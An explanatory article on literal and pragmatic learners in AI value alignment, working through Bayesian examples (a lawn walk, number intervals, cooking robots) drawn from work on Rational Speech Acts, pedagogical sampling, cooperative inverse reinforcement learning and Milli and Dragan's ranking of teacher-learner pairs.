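# Pragmatic and literal learners: how assumptions about the teacher change what an artificial learner learns

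## What literal and pragmatic learners are

An artificial learner, such as a household robot or a language model, often has to work out what a person wants from what that person says or does. A literal learner takes those words and actions at face value. A pragmatic learner assumes that the person chose them in order to be understood, so it also draws conclusions from what the person could have said or done instead. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) quotes Gerald Gazdar's definition of pragmatics as meaning minus truth conditions, or whatever an utterance conveys beyond the conditions under which it would be true. Roboticists took up the idea because designers find it hard to write down a machine's objective correctly, and one way around this is to have the machine learn the objective from people.

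### One walk along the pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a robot that knows it may always use the pavement but does not know whether it may cross the grass. The robot watches a person take the pavement to her destination. It must then decide how confident to be that the grass is off limits.

That depends on what she would have done if the grass had been open. A naive teacher tries only to do the task well, not to inform anyone. When the grass is open and both routes are equally good, she takes the grass half the time. A pedagogic teacher knows that the robot is learning from her, so she always crosses the grass when it is open, because only walking on it shows the robot that it is open. Both teachers keep to the pavement when the grass is off limits.

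Bayes' rule turns these habits into degrees of belief. The learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability before the evidence (the prior) by the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities (the posterior) add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds. The literal learner assumes a naive teacher, so its product is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for "off limits" and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for "open". These add up to 3/4, so its posterior for "off limits" is 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. The pragmatic learner assumes a pedagogic teacher, who would never use the pavement if the grass were open. Its product for "open" is therefore 1/2 × 0 = 0, and its posterior for "off limits" is 1.

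The two learners draw different conclusions only when the person takes the pavement. Had the person crossed the grass, both would be certain that it was open. After the pavement walk, the literal learner puts "off limits" at 2/3 and the pragmatic learner puts it at 1, so both would still guess "off limits". This difference in confidence can change their guesses when the prior favours "open". If nine lawns in ten are open, the literal learner puts "off limits" at 2/11, or about 0.18, and guesses that it may cross. The pragmatic learner stays at 1 unless it was already certain that the lawn was open, because it multiplies the prior for "open" by zero.

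Either kind of learner can be wrong about its teacher, and it learns worse when it is. A pragmatic learner concludes too much from a naive teacher's walk, and a literal learner concludes too little from a pedagogic teacher's. Milli and Dragan use the term "misspecification" for this mismatch between the learner's model of the teacher and the real teacher.

### The ladder of teachers and learners

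The example has four roles, each of which builds on the one before. Write r for a reward function, the rule that gives the value of each outcome, and d for a demonstration. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to": compute the right-hand side for every option, then scale the results so that they add up to 1. With even priors, Milli and Dragan's definitions come to this:

- The naive teacher, T0, favours demonstrations that earn a high reward: T0(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d)).
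- The literal learner, L0, applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the teacher is T0: L0(r | d) ∝ T0(d | r).
- The pedagogic teacher, T1, favours demonstrations that lead L0 to the right answer: T1(d | r) ∝ L0(r | d).
- The pragmatic learner, L1, applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the teacher is T1: L1(r | d) ∝ T1(d | r).

The T0 formula gives two routes with the same reward the same probability, so the naive walker is equally likely to take either. Inferring a reward function as L0 does, by assuming that the observed behaviour only pursues that reward, is called inverse reinforcement learning.

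The T1 formula as it stands does not make the pragmatic learner certain that the grass is off limits. L0 gives "open" a probability of 1/3 after a pavement walk and 1 after a walk on the grass. A teacher who picks routes in that proportion crosses open grass three times in four and takes the pavement the fourth time. After a pavement walk, a learner who expects this teacher gives "off limits" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 4/5. To be certain, the learner must expect a teacher who *always* crosses the grass when it is open. That teacher picks the most informative demonstration every time, which Milli and Dragan consider unrealistic to require of people.

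The levels can continue past L1. A teacher T2 could aim her demonstrations at L1, a learner L2 could expect T2, and so on. In the grass example, the posterior for "off limits" rises with each level, from 2/3 to 4/5, then 6/7, then 8/9. Milli and Dragan grant that in theory a teacher and a learner always gain from moving to higher levels together. Problems arise when they are at different levels.

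### The same ladder in language

The standard source for the idea that hearers read more into words than the words mean is Grice (1975), *Logic and Conversation*. Grice argued that conversation is a cooperative effort in which people expect each contribution to suit the purpose of the exchange and to be informative enough, true, relevant and clear. Hearers use that expectation to work out what a speaker implies without saying it. Grice found the same expectation outside conversation. For example, someone repairing a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass exactly four. Because the expectation also covers actions, the idea can be extended from sentences to demonstrations.

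Rational Speech Acts, or RSA, is a family of models that turns Grice's account into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its basic version in three layers. A literal listener hears an utterance u and spreads its belief over the states of the world s in which u is true, in line with its prior. A speaker then chooses among utterances with that listener in mind:

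S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α · (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

Here C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and α measures how strictly the speaker chooses the best option. A pragmatic listener infers the state from the speaker's choice: L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S1(u | s), where P(s) is the prior. With no costs and α = 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker's rule becomes the pedagogic teacher's rule, S1(u | s) ∝ L0(s | u). A larger α makes the speaker more like the walker who always crosses the grass. At α = 2, the pragmatic learner on the grass would reach a probability of 10/11 instead of 4/5.

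Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain RSA with an example about cookies. Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, and Bob takes her to mean some but not all. Suppose there were three cookies and Bob knows that she ate at least one. "Some" is true whether she ate one, two or three, so a literal listener who hears it gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only if she ate three, so a literal listener who hears it gives three a probability of 1. If Alice had eaten three, then at α = 1 she would therefore have said "all" with probability 3/4 and "some" with probability 1/4. If she had eaten one or two, "some" would have been her only true option. Bob therefore weights the three possibilities at 1, 1 and 1/4, which scale to probabilities of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, so he thinks it less likely than a literal listener does that she ate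 all three.

Like the pavement walk, "some" is consistent with either answer. It becomes informative only because a helpful speaker with the stronger answer would have used a better signal.

A listener can infer "not all" from "some", but "not all" isn't part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do", which one can say without contradicting oneself. John Stuart Mill described the inference in 1867, before Grice, in a passage reprinted in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*. He added that the hearer has to suppose the speaker knew whether it was all or not. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) built that condition into RSA in *Knowledge and Implicature*. By their description, the model predicts that the listener's interpretation depends on what the speaker knows. If Alice had looked into only one of two jars, Bob could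 infer much less about the rest from her "some".

A strong prior can also outweigh a pragmatic inference. Scontras and colleagues describe a scene with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, in which the speaker may use only one word. On hearing "blue", the literal listener splits its belief evenly between the two blue objects. The pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because the word "circle" would have identified the circle for certain. Yet a listener with good reason to expect the circle may still think it more likely. On Scontras and colleagues' account, the inference is pragmatic because it shifts belief away from what the literal meaning alone would have produced, whichever object the listener ends up favoring.

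These labels vary across the literature. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) numbers speakers and listeners in one series, so the pragmatic listener is L2 and the speakers are S1 and S3. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) contains an objection to the phrase "pragmatic speaker", on the grounds that a speaker who thinks only of how a literal listener would understand her is naive. By that usage, T1 would be called naive and T0 would need another name.

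### Two things called "literal"

The word "literal" causes a more serious confusion because researchers use it for different kinds of learner. The lowest level of RSA is usually a listener who relies on dictionary meanings, as *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) sets out. (A handout for the Stanford course CS224U has a variant that starts from a literal speaker, which is closer to T0.) Actions such as walking across a lawn have no dictionary meaning, so Milli and Dragan start from a model of ordinary behaviour, and their literal learner already infers a goal. Other researchers use "literal" for a machine that does what it is told and infers nothing.

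Sumers and colleagues describe a literal listener of this obedient sort. In their setting, a guide who knows which mushrooms are good advises a newcomer on what to pick. If the guide names a mushroom, the literal listener picks it. If the patch has none of that kind, the listener picks at random, because it has learned nothing from the instruction about what makes a mushroom good. If the guide instead describes a feature, such as blue being worth minus 2, the listener accepts that and infers nothing about the other features.

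Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare the two kinds of machine. One robot always carries out the human's "literal order". The other treats each order as evidence about what the human prefers, and acts on its estimate. In a simplified setting where each decision is independent of the next, they prove that the inferring robot never does worse in expectation than the obedient one, provided it has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of it. The two do equally well only when the human always gives the best possible order. But a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about may do better by obeying.

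The inferring robot in that comparison assumes that the person tends to give good orders and makes some mistakes, but not that the person chooses orders in order to teach. This makes it L0 on the ladder above. The kind of robot that beats "literal" obedience in 2017 is therefore the kind that Milli and Dragan, who worked on both papers, call literal in 2019. Sumers and colleagues instead assign the same inference, from an instruction back to the preferences that would make it a good one, to their *pragmatic* listener. To test Milli and Dragan's cautious advice, they use a pragmatic listener that assumes the speaker has only the present choice in mind, rather than their own literal listener.

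So results for one kind of literal learner do not carry over to the other. A pragmatic listener that outscores an order-follower in an experiment may not outscore a learner that infers goals from ordinary behaviour. Likewise, a proof in favour of the goal-inferring L0 is not a reason to build a machine that only follows orders.

### Three views of what to assume

Researchers who accept this arithmetic still disagree about which assumption to build into a machine. How people actually teach, whether like T0, like T1 or like something in between, is relevant to all of their positions. One view, which Milli and Dragan attribute to robotics research by Jaime Fisac, Dhruv Malik, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues, is that the learner should assume a helpful teacher and draw the stronger conclusions that this assumption allows. Milli and Dragan themselves argue that the learner should read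 people literally, in the goal-inferring sense, because its assumptions about them may be wrong.

On the remaining view, the learner should infer what kind of teacher it has along with the goal. Sumers and colleagues do this for the speaker's horizon, the number of future decisions she has in mind when she chooses her words. A guide who names a single mushroom is probably thinking of the patch in front of the newcomer, while one who explains that spotted mushrooms are good is probably thinking of later patches as well. The listener in their model infers the horizon and generalises from the guide's words accordingly.

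## The case for assuming a helpful teacher

The case for pragmatic machines begins with the fact that people behave differently when someone is learning from them. Someone making coffee alone does it quickly, but in front of a newcomer she may explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is kept and say what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this example against ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner expects to watch an expert doing the task efficiently. In their view, a literal learner also makes an assumption about the person, which is false whenever she is teaching. They tell designers to expect experienced users to give demonstrations "optimized for fast learning" rather than ones that earn the most reward.

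If the teacher is helpful, a literal learner misses some of the information in the teacher's choices. Cognitive scientists have worked out how much extra information a helpful choice carries, and roboticists have worked out when a person who shares a goal with a machine has reason to make such choices.

### Choosing examples in order to teach

The standard model of teaching by example comes from *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014), which contrasts teaching with two ways a learner might get examples by chance. In weak sampling, someone picks any object at random and says truthfully whether it belongs to the concept, so the example only rules out concepts that do not fit. In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the objects that belong to the concept, which favours small concepts because each member of a small concept is more likely to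 be picked.

A teacher instead picks examples for what the learner will conclude from them. The model uses the same two rules as T1 and L1, except that the teacher reasons about the pragmatic learner instead of L0. Her probability of picking an example is proportional to how strongly that learner would then believe the truth, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the truth from her choice. Shafto and colleagues use the term "pedagogical sampling" for the learner's assumption that a teacher chose its examples this way.

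As in RSA, a number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At α = 0 she picks at random among examples that fit the concept. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. They argue that always picking the single best example suits only a teacher who knows exactly what the learner considers possible and how it reasons, while a softer preference still works when the teacher is somewhat wrong about the learner.

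Each rule depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point. Shafto and colleagues start from random sampling, work out what a learner would conclude, then what a teacher would show that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. They describe the result of this reasoning and leave open whether people go through the steps in their heads. An L1 pragmatic learner stops after one round.

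A learner who assumes a helpful teacher can learn from far fewer examples. In one game, a teacher has a rectangle on a board in mind and marks points as inside or outside it. A learner who expects random points needs six particular points to be certain of the rectangle, four just outside its edges and two inside it, and may wait a long time for them. A learner who expects a teacher to choose the points can make a strong guess from two, because a teacher would put them in opposite corners. Students who played the game followed the same pattern when choosing points and when guessing rectangles.

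### An interval from two numbers

A smaller game is simple enough to work through in full. The target is an interval of at least two whole numbers between 1 and 4, so there are six possibilities: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4. Before seeing any examples, the learner considers all six equally likely. The teacher then shows two different numbers from the interval, 2 and 3. How strongly should the learner believe that the interval is exactly 2–3?

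A learner that only rules out intervals that do not fit drops 1–2 and 3–4. It has no reason to prefer any of the four that remain, so it gives each a probability of 25%.

Now suppose the learner assumes the pair was drawn at random from inside the interval. The interval 2–3 contains only one pair, so the chance of seeing 2 and 3 is 1. The intervals 1–3 and 2–4 contain three pairs each, so the chance is 1/3 for each, and 1–4 contains six, so the chance is 1/6. These chances add up to 11/6. The learner's belief in 2–3 is therefore 1 ÷ (11/6) = 6/11, or about 55%.

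The pragmatic learner assumes that the teacher chose the pair with this random-pair learner in mind. It has to work out what she would have shown for each interval:

- For 2–3 she has only one pair to show, so she shows 2 and 3 with probability 1.
- For 1–3 she has three pairs. The random-pair learner's belief in 1–3 would be 2/9 after 1 and 2, 2/3 after 1 and 3, and 2/11 after 2 and 3. She chooses in proportion to these numbers, which add up to 106/99, so she shows 2 and 3 with probability 2/11 ÷ 106/99 = 9/53, or about 0.17. By symmetry the same holds for 2–4.
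- For 1–4 she has six pairs. Belief in 1–4 would be 1 after 1 and 4, 1/3 after 1 and 3 or after 2 and 4, 1/9 after 1 and 2 or after 3 and 4, and 1/11 after 2 and 3. The total is 196/99, so she shows 2 and 3 with probability 9/196, or about 0.05.

Belief in 2–3 is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9/53 + 9/53 + 9/196), which is 72%.

| Interval | Learner that only rules out | Learner that assumes a random pair | Learner that assumes a teacher |
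|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 25% | 55% | 72% |
| 1–3 | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| 2–4 | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| 1–4 | 25% | 9% | 3% |

All three learners saw the same two numbers. Assuming that the examples were drawn from inside the interval raises the probability of 2–3 from 25% to 55%, because a short interval contains fewer pairs. Assuming that a teacher with a longer interval in mind would probably have shown its ends raises it further, to 72%. If the teacher does choose this way, 72% is correct, because the interval is 2–3 in 72% of the games in which she shows 2 and 3. The random-pair learner's 55% is then too low.

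The figure also depends on which learner the teacher has in mind. If she chooses her pair for a learner that only rules things out, the same calculation gives 65%. A pragmatic learner therefore needs assumptions about the teacher, including what kind of learner she thinks she is teaching.

### What "helpful" includes

An inductive bias is a prior assumption that makes a learner prefer some conclusions over others that fit the evidence equally well. Assuming a helpful teacher combines several such biases, and a real teacher can satisfy some of these assumptions but not others.

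| The learner assumes that the teacher | This allows the learner to | It fails with |
|---|---|---|
| knows the answer | treat her choice as evidence about the whole interval, beyond the two numbers shown | someone who has only found out that 2 and 3 are inside. She would show them for any of the four intervals that fit, so 25% is the right belief in 2–3. |
| wants the learner to succeed | expect her to show the ends of a longer interval | someone truthful who wants the learner to fail. She shows 2 and 3 whenever she can, because that pair supports the longer intervals least. The right belief is again 25%. |
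| tells the truth | drop 1–2 and 3–4 entirely | someone who lies or slips. One false example can remove the true interval for good. |
| considered the alternatives | count the absence of 1 and 4 against the interval 1–4 | someone who shows whatever pair comes to mind. If that amounts to a random pair, the right belief is 55%. |
| has the same possibilities in mind | assume that she tried to exclude the intervals it is considering | someone who thinks the learner is choosing between 1–2, 3–4 and 1–4. To her, 2 and 3 identify 1–4 beyond doubt, while the pragmatic learner gives 1–4 only 3%. |

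Unlike the other assumptions about a teacher, honesty matters to literal learners too. Even a learner that only rules out what the examples contradict goes wrong when an example is false. People sometimes mislabel examples even when they are trying to help. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people to teach a friend four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits", by writing examples that did or did not fit. On average, 6.6% of the labels were wrong. Ouyang and Frank suspect that mislabelled examples do particular damage to a learner that expects help, but they leave this conjecture for later work. Their own learners make a rule less probable each time a label contradicts it, instead of excluding it at once, so the correct rule can still recover after a wrong label.

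The assumptions of knowledge and goodwill are easier to meet than the last two in the table. The owner of a household robot normally knows what she wants and has no reason to mislead the robot. But she may not have compared her demonstration with every other one she could have given, and she probably does not know which reward functions the robot's designers allowed for.

Teachers usually choose the topic as well as the examples, and learners may have expectations about both choices. Shafto, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *Prior expectations in pedagogical situations*, had students compare pairs of people who were giving information about which animals had a certain enzyme. When the experimenters called these people teachers, students favoured the one whose fact covered more of the animal kingdom, by 0.66 on a scale from −10 to 10. When the same people were described as only "talking about"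 enzymes, students favoured the one whose fact covered less, by 0.56. Both preferences are slight, but they suggest that learners have expectations about which facts people teach, separate from any about how people illustrate them. In the interval game, a learner that expected teachers to prefer broad concepts would start with more belief in 1–4 and end with less than 72% belief in 2–3.

### A game in which teaching pays

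Shafto and colleagues assume that the teacher wants to teach, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive teaching from a person's wish to get something done. In their game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot therefore gains by learning what the person wants, and the person gains by letting it learn, though neither has learning or teaching as a goal.

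In one example of the game, the person cares about paperclips with weight θ and staples with weight 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the expert slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Her own items are worth 0.02 less than in the first case, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

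Making one of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, while making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ). One of each is therefore the better choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, though, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people in this game have a preference clear enough for expert behaviour to show.

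Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove that in some games, the person's best response to a robot that expects an expert demonstration is not to give one. The proof does not establish how common such games are or how much teaching is worth in a typical one. They also simulated a robot that learns which parts of a grid are valuable by watching a demonstrator's route across it. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, while an instructive demonstrator visits other good spots as well. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot learned more from the instructive routes on all three measures, including how much reward it later lost through its mistakes.

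In both cases a literal robot assumes the person is an expert, and the person gets better results by exploiting that assumption. In the paperclip game, a pragmatic robot that knew the person's strategy would make the same items. So these results mainly support the claim that people have reason to teach. The argument for a pragmatic robot needs one more step. If people do teach, a robot that models them correctly and makes the best use of its model can never do worse on average than one that models them wrongly. It will sometimes do better, because it can use signals that a literal robot would miss.

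### Two simulated kitchens

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that expects a person to teach it. The person is imperfect and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the reward the pair can expect from that action, given the robot's current beliefs. A larger β makes her choose the best action more reliably. Because Q includes the benefit of the robot's later help, an action that corrects the robot's false belief scores well even if it does nothing to prepare the meal. The robot accounts for this when it applies Bayes' rule to her actions.

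Q depends on how the robot will interpret each action, and that interpretation depends on Q, so Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the last move.

In one scene, the person wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup and the pair finish the meal. A literal robot expects her to act as though it already knew the recipe, so it never works out that she wants soup. She takes the same actions in both versions, so the difference in outcome is due entirely to the robot's assumption about her.

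One simulation with four recipes paired a pragmatic robot with a person who teaches, and a literal robot with a person who only does the task. At β = 5, the first pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time and the second pair 46%. The figures were 70% and 38% at β = 2.5, and 29% and 24% at β = 1, where the person errs so often that her actions carry little information. The simulated people behaved according to the robot's model of them. Because both the person and the robot differed between pairs, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

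*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger games solvable. Earlier methods had to consider every rule the person might follow, where a rule assigns an action to each recipe she could want. With three actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. Malik and colleagues noticed that this search is unnecessary. Because the person knows her recipe and the planner knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions, the planner can calculate her choice for each recipe directly. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With more than three, the old method ran out of memory.

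The solutions include some unusual signals. In one game, a sandwich needs meat and bread, and soup needs meat, bread and tomatoes. A person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, since only soup uses them. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes a move, but the robot immediately infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have taken tomatoes for soup. Pairs that coordinated this way always succeeded, while pairs with a literal robot and a person who didn't teach failed up to half the time.

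Malik and colleagues then paired each kind of person with each kind of robot in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. The figures are the share of meals that were made correctly.

| The person | Pragmatic robot that expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot that expects mistakes | Literal robot that expects no mistakes | Literal robot that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaches, without mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
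| teaches, with mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| only does the task, without mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| only does the task, with mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Success depends far more on what the person does (the rows) than on how the robot models her (the columns). The pairs succeed in more than 90% of games on average when she teaches, but when she does not, they average 70% if she makes no mistakes and 41% if she does. With a teaching person, a literal robot that expects no mistakes does as well as either pragmatic robot. The pragmatic robots beat only the literal robot that expects mistakes, and that robot is the best of the four with a person who makes mistakes and does not teach. The experiment is good evidence for Malik and colleagues' claim that teaching by the person matters for value alignment, but much weaker evidence that the robot has to assume a teacher to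 benefit from one.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people played an on-screen cooking game with a pragmatic and a literal robot. The pragmatic robot's overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clear with five recipes and absent with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot. But they had been told which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", so the pilot cannot show how people act when they don't know what a robot assumes. Many participants said they had treated both robots alike, and one said she chose ingredients to eliminate wrong recipes as quickly as possible. The researchers take this as a sign that people teach without prompting, and they call the study very preliminary.

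### Reasoning about each other without end

One round of mutual reasoning brings the learner's belief in the interval 2–3 to 72%. If the teacher then chooses her pair for that pragmatic learner, and the learner takes this into account, belief rises to 80%. Another round brings it to 84%. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) study where such a sequence ends. They call the end point cooperative inference, where the teacher's choices and the learner's conclusions are each right given the other.

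With even priors, the calculation starts from a table with a row for each signal and a column for each hypothesis, where each entry is the probability of that signal under that hypothesis. Scaling every row to add up to 1 gives the learner's beliefs, and then scaling every column to add up to 1 gives the teacher's choices. These two steps are repeated. Yang and colleagues use a 1967 theorem of Sinkhorn and Knopp to show that the table converges if it has as many signals as hypotheses and each hypothesis can be paired with a different signal that fits it.

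The cooperative index measures success as the average probability that the learner arrives at the concept the teacher had in mind. It reaches 1 only if there is exactly one way to pair hypotheses with signals. The interval game meets this condition. The intervals 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 can each be signalled by only one pair of numbers, which leaves 1 and 3 for 1–3, 2 and 4 for 2–4, and 1 and 4 for 1–4. At the limit, every interval has its own signal, and a learner that sees 2 and 3 is certain of 2–3. The walk along the pavement also meets the condition, which is why the learner's belief that the grass is off limits climbs towards 1 with each level.

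The most impressive result on the pragmatic side is that a teacher and a learner who begin with ordinary, ambiguous examples can arrive at a perfect code without having agreed on one. They only need to start from the same table and expect each other to reason in the same way.

Repeated reasoning can converge without achieving perfect transmission. If the walker strays onto forbidden grass one time in ten, a walk on the grass is possible under both hypotheses, so there are two ways to pair hypotheses with signals. After a walk on the pavement, a literal learner assigns "off limits" a probability of 0.64. Repeated reasoning raises this to 0.75 but no further. Perfect transmission requires some signals to be impossible under some hypotheses, which is seldom the case with noisy human behaviour.

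The end point also depends on where the pair start. Shafto and colleagues note that their equations generally have several solutions, and that agreeing on a starting distribution selects one. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The blue button can stand for the blue object or the red one, and either convention works perfectly if both sides follow it. If each follows a different convention, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the obvious pairing but leave open how a robot should do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the same problem in their own game. Their best pair of strategies requires that someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

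In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues extend the theory to uneven priors. They treat communication as finding the best plan for moving belief from one distribution to another, where a plan is better if its signals are easy to produce and lead the learner to the right hypothesis. They find this plan by repeatedly scaling the rows and columns of a table, and prove that small differences between the teacher's and learner's starting tables change it only slightly. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the method to lessons with several examples, where the learner updates its beliefs after each example.

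Wang and colleagues also sort earlier models by how many rounds they compute. The teaching model of Shafto and colleagues and the cooperative inference of Yang and colleagues run until the numbers stop changing, while RSA stops after one or two rounds and the robot of Fisac and colleagues after one. Wang and colleagues regard the shorter versions as approximations that are often far from the best plan. That criticism is fair if both sides can reason further, but a learner with a human teacher controls only its own reasoning. A learner that has reasoned until its numbers stop changing and sees 2 and 3 is certain that the interval is 2–3. If its teacher reasoned for only one round, the learner is wrong in 28 cases out of 100 because the interval is longer.

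## The case for reading the teacher literally

Milli and Dragan start from mismatches like this one. A designer seldom knows whether people will teach a robot or simply do the task, and users may differ, but the designer still has to build in some assumption. They ask whether it does more damage to treat a naive teacher as if she were teaching or to treat a pedagogic teacher as if she were only doing the task. They conclude that the first mistake is worse, whatever the task.

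### The ranking and its proof

Write U(T, L) for the payoff that a teacher T and a learner L earn together. It can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the learner's conclusion, as long as both of them want it to be high. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(T1, L1) ≥ U(T1, L0) ≥ U(T0, L0) ≥ U(T0, L1)

The proof uses two definitions. A learner is a *best response* to a teacher if no other learner would earn a higher payoff with her. L0 is a best response to T0, and L1 to T1, because each makes the best use of a correct model of its own teacher. A teacher is an *improving response* to a learner if she does at least as well with it as the teacher one level below her does. T1 must therefore do at least as well with L0 as T0 does, but she need not be the best possible teacher. Each inequality follows from one of these properties:

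- U(T1, L1) ≥ U(T1, L0), because L1 is a best response to T1.
- U(T1, L0) ≥ U(T0, L0), because T1 is an improving response to L0.
- U(T0, L0) ≥ U(T0, L1), because L0 is a best response to T0.

The argument doesn't depend on demonstrations or robots, so the ranking also holds for words. It still holds if levels 0 and 1 are replaced with any two neighbouring higher levels.

Milli and Dragan ask less of the teacher than of the learner because people are erratic. But a teacher who tries to be informative can still do worse than a naive one. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* proves that in RSA the listener's step never lowers the expected payoff, but the speaker's step can. Suppose there are two goals, each with its own signal, and a naive teacher gives the matching signal 90% of the time. The literal learner then assigns 90% probability to the matching goal. A speaker who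 follows the RSA rule with α = 0.9 gives the matching signal only about 88% of the time, so the literal learner does slightly worse with her than with the naive teacher, and the middle inequality fails.

### Losses on the lawn

Milli and Dragan do not score the learner in the example of the walk along the pavement, but a simple loss is the square of 1 minus the probability that the learner gives to the truth. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Half the lawns are off limits, and the pedagogic teacher always crosses the grass when it is allowed.

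With the pedagogic teacher, the pragmatic learner is always certain and always right, so its loss is 0. The literal learner errs only on the half of the lawns where the teacher takes the pavement. It assigns the truth a probability of 2/3 on those lawns, so its error there is (1/3)² = 1/9 and its average loss over all lawns is 1/18.

With the naive teacher, forbidden lawns again add 1/18 to the literal learner's average loss. In another quarter of all walks, the lawn is open but the teacher takes the pavement anyway. The literal learner then gives the truth a probability of only 1/3, for an error of 4/9. This adds 1/9 to its average loss, bringing it to 1/6. The pragmatic learner makes no error on forbidden lawns, but in that quarter of walks it gives the truth a probability of 0, for an error of 1, so its average loss is 1/4.

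The four losses, 0, 1/18, 1/6 and 1/4, rise in the order the theorem predicts. If a share p of teachers is pedagogic, the pragmatic learner loses (1 − p)/4 on average and the literal learner loses p/18 + (1 − p)/6. The pragmatic learner therefore does better only if more than 60% of teachers are pedagogic.

That threshold depends on how the learners are scored. A logarithmic penalty, which is infinite for a learner that assigns the truth zero probability, would rule out the pragmatic learner unless every teacher were pedagogic. If only the best guess counted, the two learners would tie, since their best guesses are the same. Squared error also ignores the practical consequences of a mistake. On this lawn, the pragmatic learner's only mistake is to avoid grass it could have crossed, which may lead to nothing worse than a detour.

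### What the learner can choose

The theorem compares a literal learner that has a pedagogic teacher with a pragmatic learner that has a naive one. Both the learner and the teacher differ between these pairs, but a designer can choose only what the learner assumes about the teacher. Part of the gap between the pairs comes from the teacher. In the lawn example, the gap is 1/4 − 1/18 = 7/36, and more than half of it, 4/36, is what a literal learner gains when its teacher changes from naive to pedagogic.

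The relevant quantity for the designer is therefore regret, which is how much a learner loses by using its own assumption instead of the best one for its teacher. In the lawn example, the literal learner's regret with a pedagogic teacher is 1/18 − 0 = 1/18. The pragmatic learner's regret with a naive teacher is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Literal reading is still safer by this measure, though by less than the theorem's comparison suggests.

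The theorem does not guarantee this result in other tasks. Here is a counterexample with invented figures. One household in ten has a rug that the robot must not drive over. A naive teacher crossing the room happens to walk all the way round the rug 2% of the time if it is off limits and 1% of the time if it is not. A pedagogic teacher always walks round a rug that is off limits and never round any other.

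After seeing someone walk round the rug, the literal learner assigns a probability of 0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.009), or 18%, to the rug being off limits. If nobody walks round it, that probability is 10%. The pragmatic learner's probabilities are 100% and 0%, respectively.

| Example and teacher | Literal learner's loss | Pragmatic learner's loss | Regret of the learner with the wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
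| Lawn, pedagogic teacher | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 (literal) |
| Lawn, naive teacher | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.083 (pragmatic) |
| Rug, pedagogic teacher | 0.076 | 0 | 0.076 (literal) |
| Rug, naive teacher | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.017 (pragmatic) |

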